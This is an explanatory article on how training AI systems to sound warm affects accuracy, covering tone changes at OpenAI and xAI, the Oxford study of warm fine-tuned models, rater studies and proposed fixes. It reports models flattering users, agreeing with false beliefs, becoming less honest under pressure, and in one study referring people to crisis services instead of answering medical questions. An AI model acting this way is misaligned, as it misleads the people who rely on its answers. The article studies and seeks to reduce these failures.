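OpenAI made the default tone warmer again in November 2025, and *GPT‑5.1* (2025) gives examples. Asked to explain two baseball statistics, GPT-5 offered a "no-nonsense explainer", while GPT-5.1 began with "Nice, nerd stat time" and an emoji of a cap. That opening is surface warmth, since the question was purely factual. In another example, a stressed user asks for relaxation tips, and GPT-5.1's reassurance partly answers the request. OpenAI also said that people's tastes differ, and it added the preset tones "Professional",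 "Candid" and "Quirky" to existing ones such as "Friendly" and "Efficient".

The AI company xAI went further in the same month with Grok 4.1. It used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style and personality, with other AI models as reward models. In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new version beat the old one 64.78% of the time, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update*. It also ranked at the top of a test of emotional intelligence. But The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the company's own measure of sycophancy rose from 0.07 to 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering. The version that answers directly scored 0.23, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*.

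This fits the finding that AI judges favor flattery more than people do, but xAI used different models as judges and changed more than Grok's personality. The win rate shows that users can prefer a version that is more sycophantic by its developer's measure. Because it covers the whole update, it doesn't show that they liked the warmer tone.

### What companies' documents say about tone in 2026

OpenAI repeatedly adjusted its models' tone in both directions in 2026, according to its release notes. In January the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback and, two weeks later, cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In May it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make everyday conversation more natural. *OpenAI just made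 GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes a further move toward a conversational style in June.

It is unclear from the notes how much of this came from reward models and how much from written instructions. The January update altered the system prompt, so at least one change needed no training. According to the notes, problems of tone do not always show up in benchmarks, which makes a gradual drift toward warmth easy to miss.

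OpenAI also describes the behavior it wants in a public document, the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. The Model Spec covers personality, style and honesty. Since October 2025 it has included examples of acknowledging a distressed user's feelings without endorsing unfounded beliefs, which separates warmth from agreement. An August 2026 update clarified how an assistant should respond when a request rests on a false premise.

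A written rule does not guarantee the behavior, though. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec.

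## What a model trained to be warm gets wrong

OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy when it made GPT-5 friendlier. But Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute made five other models warmer and reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that the warm versions gave more wrong answers to factual questions and agreed more often with users' mistakes.

### How the models became warm

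The researchers started with 3,667 answers from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as if the user's closest friend were speaking, without changing any facts. They told it to be empathetic, reassuring and informal, and not to use emojis. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning).

The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten answers by hand. They also instructed GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, which goes beyond surface warmth. A model that learns to validate feelings might also learn to validate beliefs, so the training may have taught it to agree with users as well as to sound warm.

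The original and warm versions then answered questions on general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exams. The researchers reworded the medical questions to sound like a worried relative, so "a 15-year-old boy" might become "my brother". GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample of them, its marks matched one human marker's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

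Some of the errors look like attempts to please. One warm model, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary. Other errors can't be explained this way. The warm GPT-4o named World War II as the deadliest war without American involvement, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

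### How much accuracy the models lost

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The simple average is 6.8 points. Ibrahim and colleagues report 7.4, from a statistical model that adjusts for the question set and the AI model.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, for example by writing "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. When the user stated a false belief, with or without a personal remark, the gap was 11 points.

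The 2025 preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each one lost, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Question only | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
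| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The models differed widely. Llama-8B lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but lost 13 points when the user was sad. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less accuracy when the user was sad than when the user was not. The overall finding about sadness therefore depends on the two Llama models and Qwen-32B.

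The same data give reason to doubt that warm models are especially prone to agree with users. On plain questions, the average error rate rose from 18.7% to 25.4%, an increase of 36%. When the user stated a false belief and nothing else, it rose from 23.5% to 32.1%, an increase of 37%. The paper's statement that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs probably also refers to a relative increase. But if errors grow by about the same proportion whether or not the user suggests a wrong answer, the warm models may just be wrong more often.

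### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, although the main averages run from 7.4 to 11.9. The abstract's range describes the worse cases. The preprint covers 90 combinations of model and type of message, and errors rose by at least 10 points in about a third of them. Nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. Only Qwen-32B had increases above 20 points, with a maximum of 27.5 when the user was both sad and mistaken. Increases on individual question sets may have been larger.

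In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which a reader could easily mistake for the typical drop. On plain questions, average accuracy fell from 81% to 75%, a relative drop of about 8%.

GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, lost 2 to 8 points of accuracy in nearly every condition. Its error rate on plain questions rose by about half, from 8.2% to 12.2%. All five models date from 2024, so the study cannot show how much accuracy today's far stronger models would lose.

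### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models two standard tests, one of broad knowledge and one of mathematics. The warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often. The knowledge test is multiple-choice, which leaves little room for a friendly tone, so a model could do well on it and still make mistakes when it answers in its own words.

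Answer length explains very little of the effect of warmth on errors. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to be cold, using the warm answers rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. If GPT-4o had introduced factual mistakes while making the answers warm, most of those mistakes would have remained in the cold versions. Yet the cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. In 79% of the conditions, they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models.

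This control has two weaknesses. The cold answers were also more concise, so the two sets of training data differed in more than warmth. The researchers trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because the cold model's training was unstable. A lower rate changes a model less, which may partly explain why the cold GPT-4o stayed close to the original.

Instructing models to be warm, rather than training them to be, had weaker and less consistent effects. According to the preprint, a warm system prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. The same prompt made Llama-70B 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions.

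The way the researchers treated refusals may also have exaggerated some losses. They left refusals out of the error rates, except on conspiracy theories, where they counted a refusal as correct. The original Llama-70B refused 4.5% of the medical questions and the warm version only 0.4%. If the original mostly refused hard questions, the warm version was scored on a harder set. But this can't explain GPT-4o's losses, because it hardly ever refused medical questions in either version.

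### The missing link to raters

The study shows that training on warm answers can make a model less accurate. It does not show that raters cause the drop in accuracy, because the models learned from rewritten text, not from anyone's preferences.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes but test neither. One is that models may learn from human writing that warmth and inaccuracy go together, because people often soften or hide the truth to be kind. The other is that raters reward warmth over correctness during preference training. All five models had been through further training before the experiment, so they could already have learned to associate warmth with inaccuracy, and fine-tuning for warmth could then have strengthened that association.

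An experiment could separate these explanations by repeating the warmth training on a model that has learned from example answers but never from raters' choices. If that model lost just as much accuracy, raters' choices would not be needed to explain the loss.

Preference training might also do less damage than the study's method, which trains a model to imitate warm answers without rewarding it for being right. A reward model usually gives at least some reward for correctness, unless raters cannot spot the errors.

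### Models that became warm and stayed accurate

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, from October 2026, argues that the training data cause most of the decline. The study also used donated ChatGPT conversations, but nearly ten times as many. The researchers trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original answers, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone depended on the subject.

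On the three question sets in this study that most closely match those in the *Nature* paper (trivia, misconceptions and medicine), accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points for the models trained on warm answers and 6.3 points for those trained on the unaltered answers. Fine-tuning on old conversations was therefore enough to make these models less accurate, regardless of tone.

This does not refute the *Nature* study, where cold training on the same conversations did little harm. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a cold model but never trained one on the unaltered answers, while the later researchers did the reverse. Training on the larger dataset may also have weakened more of the models' existing abilities. The later study tested misconceptions and medicine mainly with multiple-choice questions, which may miss errors that appear in free conversation.

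In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and had warm answers. Average accuracy on the same three question sets fell by only 0.6 points. This is the best evidence that a model can become warmer with almost no loss of factual accuracy, but training on similar questions may have offset a loss caused by warmth. The training also did less to increase empathy. On a test of answers to mental-health questions, Llama's score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm training on the donated conversations, and Qwen's fell.

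Warm training may make a model less honest without making it less knowledgeable. Another test in the study checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says in response to a neutral question. After the second round of warm training, honesty scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. The test has only 125 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points. It also gave erratic results in the first experiment, where Qwen's score rose by more than 30 points whether the model was trained on warm or unaltered answers.

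The study is less informative about sycophancy. The original models already gave sycophantic answers about 95% of the time on its test, so warmth could hardly have increased the rate.

Its results for emotional messages differ from those in *Nature*. Adding sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to medical reasoning questions cut the original Llama's accuracy from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. The warm version's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%. On trivia, emotional messages lowered accuracy by 4 points for the original Llama and 5 for the warm version.

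Other parts of the study support the Oxford findings. Giving GPT-4o-mini the Oxford team's warm instructions reduced its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward one model for empathy, which is closer to how preference training works. The model became more empathetic but recalled fewer facts and became less honest. This was a single training run on a small model, and it rewarded empathy itself, not the answers raters prefer.

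The researchers also criticize the warmth score devised by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, which the Oxford team used to choose its warm models. The score matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. Empathy and warmth are not identical, and the Oxford team separately confirmed that people found its models warmer. The criticism casts more doubt on Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's own finding that raters prefer less warm answers.

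### Whether users notice the errors

Extra errors matter less if users catch them, but people are poor at this when nobody tells them the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI model. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an accurate assistant 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. The experiments did not vary warmth, but flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion.

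In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied both warmth and correctness. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. For half of the participants, the answers opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and a friendly closing line. The factual content was the same in both versions. Participants could search the web.

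When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm (p = .030). The estimate implies that warmth doubled the odds of agreement, which would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to 67%. But the effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (p = .057), so warmth may have made people more agreeable in general rather than worse at spotting errors.

Warmth also did not significantly reduce participants' own accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth did not significantly affect how often people checked other sources either. That depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

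A second experiment by the same researchers found that warmth can make people less receptive. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in Britain read experts' advice on the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against that advice. Greetings, praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. This loss largely disappeared when the assistant also tailored its explanations to the participant's job or hobbies. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people changed their decision about the budget. The budget question had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether warmth hides mistakes.

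A warm tone may also make an assistant seem slightly more able than it is. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium increased its rated competence by 0.44 points, and warmth beyond that added nothing. Raising the competence of its answers from minimal to medium increased the rating by 2.47 points. People can evidently tell a capable chatbot from an incapable one when the difference is large, but they would find it much harder to notice that a warm model gets an extra 7 answers in 100 wrong.

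## Ways to keep tone from standing in for substance

Many people like a friendly assistant, and in most conversations it does no harm. A developer who removed the friendliness just because raters reward it would ignore a real preference and make some answers worse, since a person in distress may need sympathy as well as facts.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, found that pushing a model to be accurate can make it worse at acknowledging users' feelings. They had eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, talk with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. An AI judge scored the conversations for sycophancy and, separately, for how well the model acknowledged the user's feelings without exaggerating them. When a system prompt told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its failure rate for sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failure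 rate for acknowledging feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, which a developer measuring only sycophancy would have missed. The failure rate for acknowledging feelings rose for all eight models, though for three of them the rise could be due to chance.

Still, wanting a friendly answer is different from believing an answer because it is friendly. A developer can let people choose a tone and also stop tone from counting as evidence of correctness. In terms of a reward model's scores, the goal is

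score = quality of the content + taste × warmth

where taste can differ between users, and the estimate of quality does not depend on surface warmth. Taste also has to stay small compared with correctness. If being correct adds 0.50 to the score and a user's taste for warmth adds 0.58, a friendly wrong answer beats a plain correct one even though the reward model has judged the quality of both perfectly.

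Raters choose between two answers based on each answer's overall appeal, so ordinary preference data cannot separate its quality from the rater's taste in tone. Developers can try to separate the two when they collect ratings, clean the data, train the models or release the assistant.

### Collecting the ratings

The most direct method is to have raters score tone and correctness separately. This helps only if they can judge each without being influenced by the other. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with assertive answers rather than warm ones. The researchers told language models to write either cautiously or with authority, then asked crowdworkers to mark several kinds of error, judging each kind separately and checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves.

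| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The true error rates are uncertain, because the researchers knew what they were testing and their percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 answers per style. But the crowdworkers clearly missed many errors, even though they were told to look for them.

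Hosking and colleagues also showed raters some answers that belonged to a different question. These answers were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, yet raters marked them down for factual errors as well as for relevance. A bad overall impression had apparently affected the raters' judgment of accuracy, which should have been independent of it. A good impression from a warm tone might likewise make an answer seem more accurate, but the experiment did not test warmth.

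Separate scoring still had some benefit. When raters first checked an answer for specific errors, those errors affected their overall scores more than they affected the scores of raters who had no checklist. A stricter version would have one group judge tone and another judge correctness, using a copy of the answer without its friendly wording. Rewriting the answer could introduce errors, so someone would have to check the copies.

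Better-qualified raters may also help. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), experts were less biased toward long answers than crowdworkers were, and GPT-4 was the most biased. Raters can also use tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that more than 90% of the comparisons it classed as objective mostly involved mathematics, programming, specialized knowledge or looking up information, all of which software can help check. Language models that followed human guidance and could look things up matched a set of reference labels more often than people or models did on their own. Because people made those labels, a high match rate does not rule out mistakes they share with the models.

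A cheaper check is to ask raters for written reasons. Wang and colleagues searched the reasons in Nvidia's dataset for words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", and found them in 62.4% of the reasons for scientific and technical questions and 55.1% of those for programming. These figures are imprecise because a rater can care about correctness without using these words, and the list also included less specific words such as "understanding". But a developer could search the same way for comparisons where the only stated reason is that an answer was "friendly", and have someone check the facts in those.

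Developers could also include a few hundred matched pairs, answers that differ only in tone, in each dataset to measure how much its raters reward tone. These pairs are artificial, and raters are likely to notice the tone more than they would in ordinary work. Developers can also check whether the rest of a planned dataset varies enough in tone to be informative before they pay any raters, because the method that Movva and colleagues used to find differences between answers needs only the answers.

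Developers should also record where raters live, because otherwise nobody can test whether a preference for warmth varies by country. PRISM did this for 1,500 participants from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). Many datasets contain less, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that researchers cannot count on even an anonymous ID for each rater and usually know nothing about workload, breaks or earlier tasks. Without such details, researchers can mistake an employer's effect on ratings for a country's. But detailed records make it easier to identify individual raters, so developers have a reason to limit what they publish.

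### Cleaning the data

Developers can also correct preference data after collecting them. Movva and colleagues did this for refusals. Arena's voters often chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that declined. The researchers found the comparisons where the two answers differed most in this way, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a small reward model on the edited data.

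Without relabeling, the reward model gave the safe answer the highest score on only 8.9% of safety questions, when choosing at random would give 25%. After 1,000 swaps the figure was 46.2%, and scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The gain is large for such a small intervention, though the reward model still failed on more than half of the safety questions.

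Nobody in this experiment relabeled comparisons for tone, which would be harder to justify than relabeling for safety. A developer can reasonably decide that a label is wrong when voters choose instructions for a crime over a refusal, but voters who choose the friendlier of two equally good answers have made no mistake. Swapping the labels on all such ties would train the reward model to penalize warmth.

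Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between a warm and a plain answer of equal quality, and raters chose the warm one in 640. A reward model trained on these comparisons adds 0.58 to an answer's score for warmth. Reversing 140 of the choices for warm answers leaves 500 wins on each side, and the bonus disappears. Reversing 280 leaves the warm answers only 360 wins, so the model subtracts 0.58 instead. A developer who wants to remove the bonus therefore needs to measure it first, using pairs of answers that match in quality but differ in warmth.

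It would be safer to swap labels only where a fact-check has found that raters chose a warm wrong answer over a plain correct one. This corrects mistakes and leaves harmless preferences alone. But it requires checking every candidate and might leave a small bonus for warmth in subjects where nobody can check. Cleaning the data may also not be enough by itself. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic.

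### Training the reward model

Developers can add new examples that train the reward model to ignore certain features, instead of changing existing labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this for the five features, such as jargon and vagueness, on which it had found that reward models differ from people. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, for example by filling it with jargon, and created a new pair in which the original chosen answer beat this rewritten one. They then trained the reward models further on the new pairs and some ordinary ones.

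On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The method reduced disagreement most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, and jargon, by 17.1 points.

For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the new examples pushed them further in that direction. The answer with the unwanted feature loses in every new pair, so the reward model is trained to penalize the feature when it should ignore it. The method could overcorrect for warmth in the same way, though the researchers did not test this.

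Including both pairs where the plain answer is better and pairs where the warm answer is better would avoid this problem. Suppose good content adds c to an answer's score and warmth adds w. A plain good answer then beats a warm poor one by c − w, and a warm good answer beats a plain poor one by c + w. If c is 1, the reward model's total training loss on the two pairs is lowest when w is 0, at 0.63, and rises to 0.68 when w is 0.5 or −0.5. With only the first pair, the loss keeps falling as w becomes more negative, so the model learns to lower the scores of warm answers.

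Developers can also control for style statistically, as Arena did when it adjusted its rankings. In a reward model, they can give style its own term and leave that term out when training the assistant. *Preference learning in shades of gray* shows part of how this could work. Its reward models received the text along with four measurements: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the request. The researchers wanted to predict raters' choices better, and the measurements helped, so they kept the terms. None of the four measured warmth. Leaving out a warmth term might also achieve little, because the model still reads the text and can reward friendly wording through its general judgment of the answer.

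Controlling for tone can also remove real quality that accompanies it. Suppose warm answers beat plain ones 64% of the time, a log-odds advantage of 0.58, while matched pairs show that tone alone wins only 55%, an advantage of 0.20. The other 0.38 comes from content, perhaps because the models that write warmly also give more practical advice. A developer who subtracts the full 0.58 would score the warm answers the same as the plain ones, although their better content should win about 59% of comparisons. Subtracting 0.20 would keep that advantage. If the warm answers instead contain more errors, the measured advantage understates the effect of tone, and subtracting it would correct too little.

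A single adjustment for tone would also penalize warmth in replies to people who need sympathy, where it belongs in a good answer.

### Reward models for raters who disagree

A reward model that gives each answer a single score has to average the preferences of raters who like warmth with those of raters who don't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes two main alternatives. One uses information about the raters to learn separate scores for groups or individuals, and the other has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer.

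*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using a set of reward models that reproduces the split among raters. If 64% of raters prefer the warm answer, reward models with 64% of the total weight should score it higher. The researchers add reward models one at a time, training each on the disagreement that the earlier ones fail to reproduce. The set matched the raters' split more closely than the best possible single reward model could. Each reward model can then be used to train a separate version of the assistant, so some versions would be warm and others plain. The method does not require knowing which group a rater belongs to, but someone still has to decide which version each user gets.

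*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) instead uses reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. The distribution more often had several separate peaks when human raters disagreed more about the answer. A developer could use these peaks to find answers that divide people, but the peaks don't show whether people disagree about tone.

These methods work better for questions of taste than for questions of fact. If 40% of raters miss the mistake in a friendly but wrong answer, an accurate model of their disagreement will favor that answer 40% of the time. *Hidden Consensus* stresses that raters can disagree because several answers are acceptable, which is often true of tone but seldom of a drug dosage. A developer would therefore need to model disagreement about tone but check factual claims directly.

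Shapira and colleagues, whose formula shows how training amplifies a preference, also derived a penalty for agreement that cancels this amplification. But *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that such a penalty doesn't reward a model for disagreeing when it has good reason to. A similar penalty on warmth could stop an assistant from becoming steadily friendlier, but it wouldn't make the assistant more accurate.

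### Training for warmth and accuracy together

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* tested whether a model does better if it learns when to be warm. The researchers reused the requests from their second round of warm training, but matched the tone of each answer to the source of the request. About 40% of the answers were direct (mathematics, logic and law), 29% professional (medicine and safety), 17% warm (emotional support) and 15% firm (questions that invite sycophancy). They compared the resulting models with the uniformly warm ones.

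Matching the tone to the task made the models more honest under pressure than uniform warmth did, with honesty scores 15 points higher for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek, though the last difference could be due to chance. But accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medical questions fell by an average of 1.9 points with matched tones, compared with 0.6 points with uniform warmth. The uniformly warm models also seemed more empathetic, scoring highest in 17 of 18 comparisons across six automatic measures of empathy and three models.

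The researchers acknowledge that assigning one tone to a whole dataset is crude. A frightened patient's question counts as medical, so the model learns to answer it in a professional tone. Choosing the tone for each message would avoid this.

The researchers leave to future work a form of reinforcement learning that rewards empathy and correctness together. How the two are combined would matter. One possibility is

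reward = correctness × (1 + 0.2 × warmth)

where correctness and warmth are each 0 or 1. A plain correct answer earns 1, a warm correct answer earns 1.2, and a wrong answer earns nothing however friendly it is. If the developer simply added the two scores, a model that did not know the answer could still gain something by being charming. Multiplying them removes that incentive, but only where someone or something can check the answer.

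A model trained on scores from a judge of warmth could also learn to satisfy the judge instead of treating people better. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training on their own scores for this reason.

### Choosing a tone at the time of use

Once a model is in use, the simplest way to respect different tastes is to let people choose, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's preset tones. A system could also learn a user's preferences from earlier choices. Movva and colleagues tried this for formatting, which they considered safer to personalize than political content. They used up to 16 of each rater's conversations to learn whether that rater preferred paragraphs or lists. Knowing this single preference improved predictions of the rater's other choices by a small amount, about one percentage point.

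Warmth is less clearly harmless than formatting, because in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed more often with a chatbot's wrong answers when its tone was warm. A person who chooses a friendly tone has not asked to be misled, so the setting should change only the wording.

Instructions alone do not guarantee that a model will stay accurate when its tone changes. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, GPT-4o-mini solved 91.5% of mathematics problems with a plain system prompt, but its score fell to 84.6% as the prompts became warmer. A prompt that asked for warmth only with emotional content kept the score within about a point of the original. For Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt asking for warmth everywhere raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65% but lowered accuracy on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Developers therefore need to test every tone setting on every model, with several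 kinds of question.

A well-designed prompt can avoid much of the conflict between warmth and honesty. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote one that told models to hold their position under pressure and to acknowledge what the user had shared. It cut the sycophancy failure rate from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Failures to acknowledge feelings stayed as rare as before or became rarer. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy further, so some conflict remains. The researchers adjusted the combined prompt by hand until it did well on their test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

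Developers can also steer a model by changing its internal activity while it writes. They record the average activity for examples that show a trait and for examples that don't, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding the result to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic at the same time. The table gives the model's scores for each trait in percent.

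| Change to the model | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, by the usual method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separated traits | 51.5 | 43.0 |

When Ogasawara and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama 2 7B, the model also lost more than half of its warmth, because the two traits correspond to similar patterns of activity in the model. They then treated the two patterns as separate coordinates so that they could change one without changing the other. This recovered some of the warmth, but the model was still much colder than at the start. Adding warmth alone did not make the model more sycophantic, though its sycophancy was already so high that there was little room for an increase. Llama 2 7B dates from 2023 and is very small by today's standards, so the traits might overlap less in a newer model.

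Whatever method a developer uses, the final check should include emotional messages, because people who are upset also ask factual questions. The test in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* combined 1,664 ordinary questions with four kinds of emotional remark, placed either before or after the question.

For the Llama model trained with matched tones, an emotional remark lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.1 points when it came before the problem and by 6.9 when it came after. Happy remarks generally reduced accuracy the least, but every model tested gave its lowest or joint-lowest rate of safe answers after them. Desperate remarks made the Llama models more honest, but caused the largest losses in medical reasoning for two of the three. A developer who tested a warm setting only with sad messages would miss these problems.
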